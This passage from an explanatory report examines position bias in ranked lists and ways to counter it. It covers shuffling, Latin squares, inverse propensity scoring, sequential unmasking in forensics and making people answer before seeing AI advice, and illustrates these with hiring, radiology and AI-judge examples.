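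AI agents that shop for people show similar effects. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave three models a page of eight products in two rows of four and randomised the positions. They estimate that if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and a product in the middle of the top row about five times as often. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced its effect. A randomly assigned "Overall Pick" badge also raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model.

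More recent agents may be less sensitive to rank. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compares field data on human shoppers with 7,000 sessions by agents using five models. The agents looked at more of the listings than people did, and a low rank did less to reduce their chance of inspecting a product. Position affected the agents' final choice mainly when the researchers set them to reason only briefly.

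A firm can reduce the effect of presentation order on the AI's verdicts by running each comparison in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie, or by averaging over several random orders. Xu and colleagues found that, among models whose agreement with human ratings improved, three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

If the firm does neither, the order of the applications can also bias the software and the recruiter in the same way. Suppose both read the applications alphabetically and favour the first. They will agree on Adler partly because of her surname, and their agreement will look like independent support.

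### Whom the ranking serves

Accuracy also depends on what a system is built to predict. A job site might rank applicants by how well they would do the work, or by how much money the site would make from each hire. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) compared a ranking that served the user with one that also served the platform.

The 284 participants in the final sample chose from lists of lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with different probabilities. Schleef first measured how each person felt about risk to estimate how much each lottery was worth to them. One algorithm ranked 20 lotteries by that value alone. The other subtracted each lottery's average cost to the platform, so it favoured lotteries that the person would like but paid out little. Each algorithm showed its top ten. Participants made ten choices with each algorithm and could see which was in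 use, but Schleef didn't tell them how either worked.

People chose the top lottery 44.6% of the time when the list was ranked in their interest and 21.3% of the time when it was ranked by the platform's algorithm. So they noticed a difference and looked further down the platform's list. Even so, the lotteries they chose from that list paid $0.70 less on average, a large loss when the best prize was $10.

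The order of the list wasn't the only cause of that loss. The algorithms also decided which ten of the 20 lotteries people saw, so the best one may not have been among them. The experiment shows that people make better choices with a ranking designed for the user than with one designed partly for the platform. But no one chose from a shuffled list, so the experiment can't show how either ranking compares with no ranking.

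After 20 rounds, participants could spend up to $1 to make one of the algorithms more likely for the last ten. On average they paid $0.14 towards the one that served their interests, but how much a person paid was almost unrelated to how much better they had done with it. A recruiter would probably find it even harder to tell how much a ranking was helping her, because she can't see how good an accountant each applicant would be, while the participants could see the exact odds of every lottery on the screen.

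## What does shuffling the list fix, and what does it cost?

Shuffling stops a position effect from favouring the same option every time. If many people review the options independently, their biases towards the top place cancel out. But position still sways each person, and those who read only part of the list can no longer use the ranking to find the best option. That loss can be large when the AI system is fairly accurate, but it is much smaller if the firm shuffles only the options that the system can't tell apart.

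### Ways to change the order

The simplest method is to shuffle the list each time a reviewer opens it. With five applicants, the software picks one of 120 possible orders at random. The NBER now shuffles the list separately for each copy of its weekly email. If the software shuffles only once and shows everyone the same order, whoever lands on top has an advantage with every reviewer.

With a small panel, random shuffling can put some applicants near the top more often than others. If two reviewers each get a separately shuffled list of two applicants, they will see the same order half the time. Rotating the list prevents this. The first reviewer sees the original list, the second sees it with the top applicant moved to the bottom, and so on until each applicant has been in each place once.

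But rotation keeps the same neighbours together. If Mensah is directly below Lis in the original list, she comes right after him for every reviewer except the one whose list starts with her. In Applied's hiring experiment, an average answer scored higher right after a very weak one, so an applicant who nearly always follows someone weak would keep that advantage.

A balanced Latin square solves both problems. Each option appears equally often in each place and comes directly after each of the others equally often. For four applicants, four orders are enough:

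| Reviewer | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adler | Lis | Hurst | Mensah |
| 2 | Lis | Mensah | Adler | Hurst |
| 3 | Mensah | Hurst | Lis | Adler |
| 4 | Hurst | Adler | Mensah | Lis |

Five applicants need ten orders, so a complete balance would take ten reviewers or a multiple of ten.

Radlinski and Joachims propose randomly swapping neighbouring results, which changes the order less than shuffling the whole list. One coin toss decides whether the pairs start from the first result or the second, and a separate toss for each pair decides whether to swap it. On average, about half of the results stay where they were.

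### Shuffling only the close calls

A firm can also shuffle only the options whose scores are too close to separate and keep the rest in ranked order. It then has to decide what counts as close. If it treats applicants within three points of each other as tied, Adler (91) is tied with Lis (88), and Lis is tied with Mensah (87), but Adler isn't tied with Mensah.

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, avoid a cut-off. Suppose that two products have ten reviews each, with averages of 3.9 and 3.8 stars. This is only weak evidence that the first product is better, so they consider it highly unfair to list it first every time. Their rule is:

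chance of a place in the top *k* ≥ φ × probability of truly being among the best *k*

The rule applies to every option and every *k*. The number φ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a stricter fairness requirement. To reach φ = 1, the software can draw a quality for each option from the range that the evidence supports, then sort the options by these values, with new draws for each viewer. Lis will come above Mensah in 55% of the lists if he has a 55% chance of being better than her, and Demir will rarely reach the top.

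This rule aims to be fair to the options rather than to help the chooser. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that always ranking by expected quality serves the chooser best, under common assumptions about how people use lists. But the chooser loses little when two options are close, because the one that moves up is nearly as likely to be the better one. The researchers tested their approach on film ratings and in a system that recommended papers at a 2020 data-mining conference, where half of the users got the fairer rankings. They conclude that users lost little even with a high level of fairness.

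### One hundred and one reviewers

Suppose Lis and Mensah are equally good, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of choosing whoever is listed first. If all 101 reviewers see Lis first, about 61 will choose him on average, and he will win a majority about 98% of the time, even though the order has only a modest effect on each reviewer.

If the list is shuffled separately for each reviewer, each one has a (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 50% chance of choosing Lis, so each applicant wins half the time.

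A panel needs shuffling more than a single recruiter does. To see why, suppose that Lis is slightly better than Mensah, so reviewers choose him 65% of the time when he comes first and 45% of the time when he comes second:

| Order | One reviewer chooses Lis | A majority of 101 chooses Lis |
|---|---|---|
| Lis always first | 65% | Over 99% |
| Mensah always first | 45% | 16% |
| Fresh shuffle for each reviewer | 55% | 84% |

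For one reviewer, the AI's order is better than a random one if the AI puts the better applicant first more than half the time. For a panel, the AI must do so about 82% of the time. A panel can combine many weak judgements into a good one, but only if the reviewers judge independently and their judgements aren't all biased in the same direction.

When a lone recruiter reads a shuffled list, position still decides some of her choices, but chance determines which applicant benefits. This is fairer to Lis and Mensah, because neither is favoured before the draw, but it doesn't make her a better judge. She also can't cancel the effect by repeating a comparison in reverse order, as a firm can with an AI judge, because she will remember her first judgment.

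The 60% in this example is realistic. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) asked 498 online workers to pick the best answer to questions about English usage. Some workers saw a made-up score beside each answer, with the highest first. They chose the first of two answers 58% of the time. When there were eight answers, they chose one of the top four 68% of the time.

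Other workers saw answers without scores, in a new random order for each person. They still favoured the top answers when there were eight, so shuffling hadn't removed the position effect. When there were two, they favoured the second, and the researchers don't know why. Shuffling has an advantage here over trying to correct for a known bias, because it works without anyone knowing which position people prefer.

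*Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) reports a similar result from an online labour market, where raters chose one of six descriptions shown in random order. They picked whichever description came first 25.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an even split. The paper suggests that some raters didn't read the choices and that others stopped at the first one that seemed about right. Shuffling kept these raters from favouring any one description. However, a worker with a single rating could still gain or lose depending on which description happened to come first.

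### What a reader misses in a shuffled list

All these reviewers could easily look at every option. With long job applications, a recruiter may not read them all, and the order then affects whether she sees the best one. Suppose that she always examines the application in first place, and examines those in second to fifth place 60%, 40%, 30% and 20% of the time. The AI puts the best of the five applicants first 70% of the time and in a random lower place otherwise. In the AI's order, the chance that she examines the best application is:

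0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) ÷ 4 ≈ 81%

In a shuffled list, the best application is equally likely to be in any place:

(1.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) ÷ 5 = 50%

Shuffling raises the best applicant's chance of being read from 37.5% to 50% when the AI is wrong, but lowers it from 100% to 50% when the AI is right, which happens more often. With these reading habits, the AI's order is better as long as the AI puts the best applicant first more than 20% of the time, the rate that picking at random would achieve.

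The milder methods lose less:

| Display | Chance that she examines the best application |
|---|---|
| AI's order | 81% |
| AI's first choice on top, other four shuffled | 81% |
| Neighbours swapped, as Radlinski and Joachims propose | 75% |
| All five shuffled | 50% |
| Any order, but she must examine all five | 100% |

Shuffling the lower four does no harm here because the AI's order below the top was already random. Shuffling also does little harm whenever the scores it ignores are only weakly related to quality. A real system's second choice is probably better than its fifth on average, so shuffling them would do some harm.

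The 50% figure holds only if the recruiter reads a shuffled list the same way as a ranked one. If she knows the order means nothing, she may read further. To get back to 81%, she would have to examine about four of the five applications on average, up from two and a half.

The reliable way to remove the loss is to make her examine all five, since she then sees the best application whatever the order, but this doubles her reading. Dror and Wertheim's fingerprint examiners had to examine every candidate on their lists, and moving the true match down the list had no detectable effect on how often they missed it. A firm with 200 applicants probably can't require this. It could use the AI's ranking to select ten applications and have recruiters read all ten in random order, though the ranking would still determine which 190 go unread.

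### When the right answer always comes first

Researchers also use shuffling to separate what people know from where they tend to click. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without shuffling. The team gave online participants questions from several test sets, including GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. GPQA's source file stores the correct answer first, and the team's software kept that order, so the correct answer was always Option 1.

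Participants chose Option 1 in 38.2% of their 513 responses to these questions. In 1,618 responses to multiple-choice questions from the other sets, which listed the options in random order, they chose Option 1 20.9% of the time. The difference is far too large to be chance. The team describes it as a positional bias, but not one strong enough to dominate people's answers.

The figures can't show that, because Option 1 was always the correct answer on GPQA. If participants knew the answer 17.6% of the time and otherwise guessed evenly among the four options, they would choose Option 1 in 17.6% + (82.4% ÷ 4) = 38.2% of responses without any position effect. The result would be the same if nobody knew any of the answers and 38.2% of responses went to whichever option was listed first. Many mixtures of the two explanations would also fit. Knowledge plausibly explains part of the result, since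 participants could search the internet and consult AI tools.

The 20.9% isn't conclusive either, because the other questions covered different subjects and the study's multiple-choice questions had from 2 to 11 options. Even people guessing at random would therefore have chosen Option 1 at a different rate on those questions than on GPQA.

If the team had shuffled the GPQA options, the results would have shown whether knowledge or position was responsible. If it was knowledge, the correct answer would have got 38.2% of the choices wherever it appeared. If it was position, Option 1 would have got 38.2% whichever answer was there, and the correct answer would have got only 25% overall.

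*A tale of two test setups* (2019) shows the benefit of shuffling in a test on electricity and magnetism. On two hard questions with shuffled options, people who answered very quickly favoured the first four positions, while those who took a reasonable time spread their choices almost evenly across all positions. Position evidently influenced the quick group's answers, and this would have been harder to see with a fixed order.

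The mistake probably did little harm to the GPQA study's main conclusions, because GPQA supplied only 88 of the 952 questions in the final test. But it makes participants' 38.3% accuracy on those 88 questions hard to interpret. The study has a similar problem with other participants, who saw the AI's two most likely answers. The team suspects that these people anchored on the first suggestion, because they sometimes passed over a correct second one. Showing the two suggestions in random order would help check this.

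### Tests of shuffling as a remedy

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, came close to testing the effect of shuffling only tied options. Until August 2009, it listed answers with the same score from oldest to newest, and then it began to list them in random order. Burghardt and colleagues studied votes on Stack Overflow, the network's programming site, from before and after the change, in cases where two answers were tied.

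The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when it always came first than when the order was random. On pages with 15 answers, for example, it got about 45% of the votes for the tied pair when it always came first and 35% when the order was random. The researchers infer that, with random order, it got about 45% when it happened to come first and 25% when it came second. Voters were as easily swayed by position as before, but the older answer no longer got all the benefit.

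An earlier study of the same change found no significant position effect, apparently because it pooled pages with few answers and pages with many. The effect grew with the number of answers on the page.

The change made voting fairer to newer answers, but we can't tell from the votes whether readers ended up with better ones. Burghardt and colleagues suggest a way to get both fair voting and better answers for readers. A site would first show answers in random order without scores, count each answer's votes across all positions, and then list those with the most votes first. In their experiment, the same answers tended to be popular whether workers chose from two or from eight, which suggests that the counts reflected something about the answers themselves.

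*Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) provides better evidence that some randomness can help the people choosing. Its experiment ran for 45 days on a website where 962 volunteers could mark jokes and quotations as funny, neutral or not funny. One randomly chosen group saw 1,000 items in order of popularity. The other group's list was also ordered by popularity, except that items nobody in the group had viewed yet appeared in random order from 21st place down. Over the last 15 days, the share of votes that were "funny" was about 60% higher in the second group.

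This is probably because ranking by popularity kept new jokes near the bottom, where few people saw them, so they could not become popular. A hiring system that learns from recruiters' past choices could keep good applicants near the bottom in the same way, but a system whose scores don't depend on those choices wouldn't have this problem.

The experiment also left the top 20 places unchanged, so it supports giving unseen options a chance but not shuffling a whole list. Pandey and colleagues warn that too much randomness would push good pages down and cancel the benefit. In their simulations of search engines, about 10% randomisation worked best, meaning that each place open to new pages had a one-in-ten chance of getting one. The search engine could also leave the first result out of the randomisation.

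*On Design of Problem Token Questions in Quality of Experience Surveys* (2018) found that shuffling the list of problems in a survey about call quality had little effect on the response rate. The rate didn't detectably change after audio calls. After video calls it fell by 1.6% of its previous level, which the researchers considered an acceptable tradeoff. However, ticking a box about picture quality takes only a second or two, so this is weak evidence about the drawbacks of shuffling long job applications.

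The proposal matters most in fingerprint matching, face recognition and hiring, but none of the experiments described so far in those fields gave one group the system's real order and another a list they knew was shuffled, then compared their accuracy, speed and satisfaction. The extra reading time in the five-applicant example is therefore calculated rather than measured. None of these experiments compared rotation or balanced orders with a fresh shuffle, either.

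### Correcting for position without shuffling every list

Search companies have to account for a result's position in the list when they use clicks to judge how good it is. Shuffling every list would do this but make good results harder to find. Companies can instead shuffle a small share of lists, measure how much position affects clicks, and use that measurement to correct the clicks from the rest.

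According to *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018), the standard way to measure position bias has been to swap the top result with the one in a randomly chosen place. Suppose people click a set of results 30% of the time in first place and 6% of the time when a swap has put them in fifth. The results are the same, so under the examination model, people must examine fifth place 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 times as often as first.

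The correction is called inverse propensity scoring, where the propensity is the examination probability. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) applied it to ranking, and *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains the principle. A click in a place that people rarely examine counts for more, and a click at the top counts for less:

corrected clicks = observed clicks ÷ examination probability

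Suppose 100 recruiters see the same list, and 50 click to invite Adler in first place while 12 click to invite Demir in fifth. If the examination probabilities for those positions are 1.0 and 0.2, Adler's corrected total is 50 ÷ 1.0 = 50 and Demir's is 12 ÷ 0.2 = 60. Demir seems to attract a larger share of the recruiters who read about him than Adler does.

But each of Demir's clicks now counts five times, so any chance variation in how many he got is also multiplied by five. The 95% margin of error is about 10 either way for Adler and about 32 for Demir, so we can't tell from these recruiters' choices which of the two is more attractive. An error in the examination probability would also distort the totals. If recruiters actually examine fifth place 30% of the time, Demir's corrected total falls to 40. If nobody ever looks at fifth place, he gets no clicks, and the correction can't estimate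 how attractive he is.

With Radlinski and Joachims' swaps, a search engine can compare two results without estimating any probabilities. When a user clicks the lower result in a pair, the search engine records a vote for it over the one above. Each result gets votes only from searches where it was the lower of the two, so position affects both totals equally. The researchers counted clicks on the lower result because eye-tracking had shown that people who click on a result have usually looked at the one above it, but less often at the one below. They prove that the better result will get votes at a higher rate, provided that clicks depend on the results' relevance and not on the particular documents, and that a result's own relevance affects its clicks more than its neighbour's does.

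Some companies may not need to shuffle their results. Search engines often try several ranking formulas, and *Estimating Position Bias* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2019) uses the records of those trials. The same result may be second under one formula and fifth under another, so the records already contain the comparison that a deliberate swap would create. The method gave better estimates than competing methods on Google Drive's search and on a search engine for academic papers. The preprint, *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018), adds that deliberate swaps are a rather inefficient way to collect this data.

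All these corrections improve the data that a system learns from, and so its future rankings. They don't help the recruiter reading today's list, who is still more likely to open Adler's application than Demir's. They also need a lot of data. A search engine may show one result to thousands of people, but only a few recruiters will see Demir's application. A recruitment site could still estimate how often recruiters examine fifth place by combining data from many vacancies, because under the examination model that rate depends on the place and not on the applicant.

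## What does hiding scores and sources achieve, and when should they be revealed?

An employer can also decide whether and when its recruiters see the system's scores. In two experiments, people had to think or answer before they saw an AI's advice. They tended to follow wrong advice less often, but they were no more accurate overall, probably because they also followed correct advice less often. Forensic scientists have a detailed procedure for what an examiner should see first, but there is little direct evidence that it makes conclusions more accurate.

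### Three ways to withhold a score

Suppose that the recruiter's firm shuffles the five applications and removes the scores from the first screen. It then has three options:

| When the scores appear | What she records first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Her final choice | The firm may compare her choice with the scores without telling her |
| After her first judgement | A provisional choice, which the software keeps | The scores appear, and she confirms or changes her choice |
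| On request or on disagreement | Her choice, unless she asks for the scores before making one | The scores appear if she clicks a button, or if the system prefers someone else |

The first option gives the firm a fully independent opinion, but she can't use the score even when it is right. The second gives the firm two records, so it can measure how far the score moved her. The third protects her judgement only if she waits before clicking. If the scores appear only on disagreement, she can also tell when the system agrees with her, because picking Lis and seeing no scores means that the system picked him too.

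Hiding the ranking requires both shuffling the list and removing the scores, because either the order or the scores would reveal it. Applicant numbers assigned in rank order would also reveal it. And if the system chose these five from 200 applicants, the recruiter still knows that it rated all five highly.

### Looking at the evidence first

In forensic science, controlling what an examiner sees first is called sequential unmasking. Dan Krane and other scientists proposed it for DNA analysis in a letter, *Sequential Unmasking* (2008). DNA from a crime scene may be degraded or come from several people, so an analyst often has to interpret ambiguous signals. If she has already seen the suspect's profile, she may interpret them in a way that fits it.

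Something similar probably happened when the FBI misidentified a fingerprint after the Madrid bombings. According to *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022), examiners studied the print of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, alongside the mark from the crime scene, without first analysing each one alone. An official review concluded that this probably encouraged circular reasoning. An examiner who knows the suspect's print may see its features in a smudged mark, then treat them as evidence that the two match. Partly because of this finding, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on working in one direction, from the mark to the suspect, according to *Biased and Biasing*.

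The original procedure let examiners change their first analysis as much as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, argued that documentation makes bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, works like this:

1. The examiner analyses the mark alone and records what she sees, with her confidence in it.
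2. She then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. She may revise her first analysis only within limits.

They suggest that a laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete them. It could also let examiners revise tentative judgements but require a blind review by another examiner before they change a confident one. They cite an FBI study in which a mistaken identification involved substantial changes to the first analysis after the examiner had seen the comparison print. Keeping both the first and revised analyses is practical, since examiners in the study behind *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* could revise their markings while the researchers recorded every change.

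The procedure delays the suspect's print because the examiner needs it to make the comparison. She doesn't need a match score to compare two prints, so a laboratory has to decide separately whether to show her one at all.

### Deciding what comes next

*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the method to expert decisions in general. Experts still start with the evidence itself and see only information relevant to their task. Three criteria determine the order in which they see the rest: how strongly it could bias them, how objective it is and how relevant it is. For example, a forensic pathologist would examine the body before learning other facts about the case (*Evaluating the validity of testimony*).

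Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet and rated common kinds of information. Higher numbers are reasons to delay the information or withhold it:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Fingerprint search rankings and output | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |
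| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The score of 4 for the biasing power of search rankings is questionable. The only study cited for it, the 2012 journal article on Dror and Wertheim's first experiment, found that the position of the true match had no detectable overall effect on how often examiners missed that match.

The criteria also don't directly cover how accurate the information is. A match score from excellent software and one from poor software could get the same ratings, although an examiner should give the first much more weight. This matters less if she eventually sees the score, but a lot if the laboratory uses the ratings to decide what to hide permanently.

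### Objections from practice

Some information is so important that delaying it could harm an investigation. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in a *Letter to the Editor* about the expanded method, discuss the case of George Floyd, who died after a police officer knelt on his neck. The pathologist declined to watch the widely seen video before the autopsy, saying he wanted to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the events leading up to a death in custody are a pivotal starting point and should never be hidden from the pathologist.

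They would hide facts such as the race of the people involved. To find such facts, they suggest that investigators imagine the same events with the identities changed, for example with a large Black man kneeling on the neck of a slight white woman. If the conclusion would change, the identities were influencing it improperly. The recruiter could similarly ask whether Demir's application would be judged differently with Adler's name on it.

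According to *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on how investigators work, it is unclear how anyone could apply the expanded method at a crime scene.

Examiners may also resist blinding. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* surveyed more than 400 forensic scientists from 21 countries. Most agreed that bias was a problem in their field, but few thought it affected them personally. Many opposed blinding and thought willpower was enough to control bias.

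The worksheet needed testing when it came out. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, quoted Quigley-McBride inviting laboratories to try it and report how well it worked. The case for the method therefore rests mostly on evidence that outside information sways examiners, not on comparisons between laboratories that use it and those that don't.

### Does a recorded first judgement hold?

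An experiment on the order of information casts doubt on the idea that a first judgement protects people from being influenced by what they see next. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) sent four cases of death from a single gunshot to members of an American association of medical examiners, and 252 people responded. For each case, everyone saw the same autopsy photographs. They also saw an account of the death with photographs of the scene, which the researchers had adapted to suggest either suicide or homicide.

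The researchers randomly assigned people to see either the autopsy or the account first. Everyone recorded a verdict after each part. This table adds up the four cases, leaving out missing answers, and gives the share of final verdicts that matched the account:

| What the account suggested | Account first, autopsy second | Autopsy first, account second |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 45% | 68% |
| Homicide | 59% | 80% |

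The account had more influence on people who had already recorded a verdict from the autopsy alone. In the group that saw the autopsy and then the suicide account, suicide verdicts rose from 13% to 68%. Among people who saw the autopsy last, about a third of final verdicts were "undetermined", compared with 17% and 9% in the groups that saw the account last.

These changes of mind may have been reasonable. In one case, the homicide account described police officers shooting a woman, while the suicide account described them losing sight of her and then hearing a single shot. Investigators should change their verdict when they learn something like that. Nearly half of the possible final answers were missing, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

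Recording the first verdict was still useful because it showed how much each final verdict depended on the account. A court could then ask whether the account was reliable. Without the first verdict on record, the final one might have looked like a medical finding.

### Radiologists who answered first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) made the same kind of comparison with an AI system's advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a confidence percentage for every finding and put a red flag beside those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing it and could then revise them.

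| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

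Answering first made the radiologists slightly less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, because only about 7% of the findings were present. Someone who marked every finding absent would have been right about 93% of the time, more often than either group.

The red flag had a clearer effect. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start marked 20% of the findings with an AI confidence just below the flag's 60% threshold and 48% of those just above it. Among those who answered before seeing the results, the figures were 25% and 40%. This second group rarely changed an answer after seeing the flags, so most of their increase must have come from the X-rays themselves. The larger increase in the first group suggests that the flag changed some answers, even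 though confidences of 59% and 61% are almost the same evidence. The flag mostly influenced answers about findings that weren't critical to the animal's health.

Average time per image was about the same in both groups, at 189 and 191 seconds. Yet the others rated the AI 4.2 out of 7 for making them faster, while those who answered first rated it only 2.5, perhaps because they disliked reopening work they had just finished.

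Seeing the AI's results immediately may also have had an advantage. When radiologists in that group marked something the AI hadn't flagged, they said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the other group. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Seeing that the AI hadn't flagged a finding may have made them more careful even when it didn't change their answer. But the estimates are imprecise, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

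### Answering, waiting or clicking first

In a larger experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several ways of making people think first, which they call cognitive forcing functions. For each pictured meal, the 199 online participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

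Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | AI shown at once | Answer, wait or click first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

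When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy more than tripled if they were forced to think, but they still did much worse than people without AI. The researchers found no significant differences between making people answer first, making them wait and making them click. A firm that mainly wants to reduce blind acceptance may therefore not need to ask for a full judgement first, although the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

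The overall results were almost equal because forcing seems to have reduced people's use of correct suggestions. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the figures imply an accuracy of about 72% on the other questions when people saw the AI at once:

(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 72%

The same calculation gives 67% for those who had to think first. On these rough figures, forcing gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost 5 when it was right. It would break even if the AI was wrong about 21% of the time:

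5 ÷ (5 + 19) ≈ 21%

With an AI that was wrong only 10% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The 5-point loss is uncertain, and the break-even point would differ for other tasks, but a delay that improves accuracy with a poor system could reduce it with a good one.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but didn't like them significantly less. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. This holds for the complete answer, which includes choosing a replacement ingredient. But when the AI was wrong, people who enjoyed hard thinking improved by 21 points at finding the right ingredient to remove, and the others improved by 17, so the difference between the groups may be small.

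Earlier studies have also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues mention a study by Green and Chen, in which asking for a prediction first slightly improved predictions, and an earlier study of their own, which found no difference.

### Do people revise enough?

The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and revised about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. They probably revised too few, because the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. Each finding was either present or absent, so one side was right in every disagreement. The AI's accuracy was 94% and the radiologists' was 90%, and their final answers differed on 11% of findings. The AI alone must therefore have been right on about 7.5% of findings, and the radiologists alone on about 3.5%.

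This result should be read cautiously. An answer counted as right if it agreed with at least half of a panel of other radiologists, and the researchers had chosen X-rays on which the panel often disagreed. The AI also did better because it raised fewer false alarms, while missing about as many real findings as the radiologists did. A vet who thinks a missed illness is worse than a false alarm might reasonably keep her answer.

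In the meal experiment, people seem to have made the opposite mistake. If those who answered first did about as well as the average for the three forcing designs, only about 27% ended up with the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, compared with 49% of people who had no AI. Many must have given up a right answer.

Experience may explain part of the contrast, because the radiologists were judging familiar images and the online workers were not. But people also need a reason to change their minds. The death investigators learned new facts about the case. The peer reviewers in Liu and colleagues' experiment learned that the graph they had judged was broken, and they revised their scores freely. The radiologists got only a percentage and a flag, which didn't show them what they might have overlooked.

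A bare score for Demir has the same problem, but if the system also reports that he lacks a required accounting certificate, the recruiter can check his application and correct either her own rating or the system's. People in the meal experiment accepted many wrong suggestions even though they were shown explanations, so a reason is most useful when the recruiter can check it.

### Checking an AI judge's grades

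Companies also ask people to check the grades that an AI judge gives to other models' answers. The essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* compares two common methods. In one, a person sees the AI's grades and corrects those she disagrees with. In the other, she grades the answers without seeing the AI's grades, and the company compares the two sets.

The essay's objection to the first method is anchoring. In an experiment it cites by Agudo and colleagues, people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. If the company then trains the judge on reviewers' corrections, any mistakes the reviewers left uncorrected will count as right answers in the training data.

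Grading independently avoids this but is slow and hard. People interpret the instructions differently, overlook details and change their standards as they read more answers. The essay favours a third method, in which experts decide what information a good answer must contain and the AI checks large numbers of answers for it. Its author is developing such tools, and the essay gives no figures showing that they work better.

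The two common methods can err in opposite directions. Suppose an AI judge marks 1,000 answers as pass or fail and gets 900 right. A reviewer who sees the grades corrects half of the 100 mistakes and changes nothing else. The company counts 50 corrections and concludes that the judge is 95% accurate rather than 90%.

Another reviewer grades the same answers independently and gets 85% right. If her errors are unrelated to the judge's, both are right on 765 answers and both are wrong on 15, so they agree on 780. A company that treats her grades as the truth will conclude that the judge is only 78% accurate. It can get closer if it knows her accuracy from answers whose correct grades it has already established:

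judge's accuracy = (agreement + reviewer's accuracy − 1) ÷ (2 × reviewer's accuracy − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.78 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (1.70 − 1) = 0.90, the true figure. The company can't make a similar correction for the first reviewer unless it knows how many wrong grades she accepted. If the independent reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the judge, the formula will overestimate the judge's accuracy.

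A sensible compromise would be to have people grade a random sample independently before seeing the AI judge's grades. They could then reread the answers where their grades differed from the AI's, and a third person who didn't know which grade came from the AI could settle any remaining disagreements. They should also recheck some answers where the grades matched, because the people and the AI may have made the same mistake.

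### Hiding where an answer came from

Identifier blinding helps that third person, and forensic laboratories use it too. In the Mayfield case, the examiners who checked the first examiner's conclusion already knew it. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite studies in which people who knew a colleague's conclusion tended to agree with it, so their opinions weren't independent support.

Laboratories can also hide which print belongs to the suspect by using an evidence lineup, in which the examiner compares the mark with several prints, some from people who are not suspects. Quigley-McBride and colleagues lower their rating of the comparison's biasing power from 4 to 2 when a laboratory uses a lineup, because examiners become more cautious about declaring a match. As with the labels on pairs of faces, lineups may reduce false identifications by changing how much resemblance people require, and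 they could increase missed identifications.

To compare two AI models' answers in the same way, a firm would remove the models' names and toss a coin to decide which answer goes on the left. Without the coin toss, a preference for one side could look like a preference for one model. Reviewers who work through many pairs could also learn which model is on which side.

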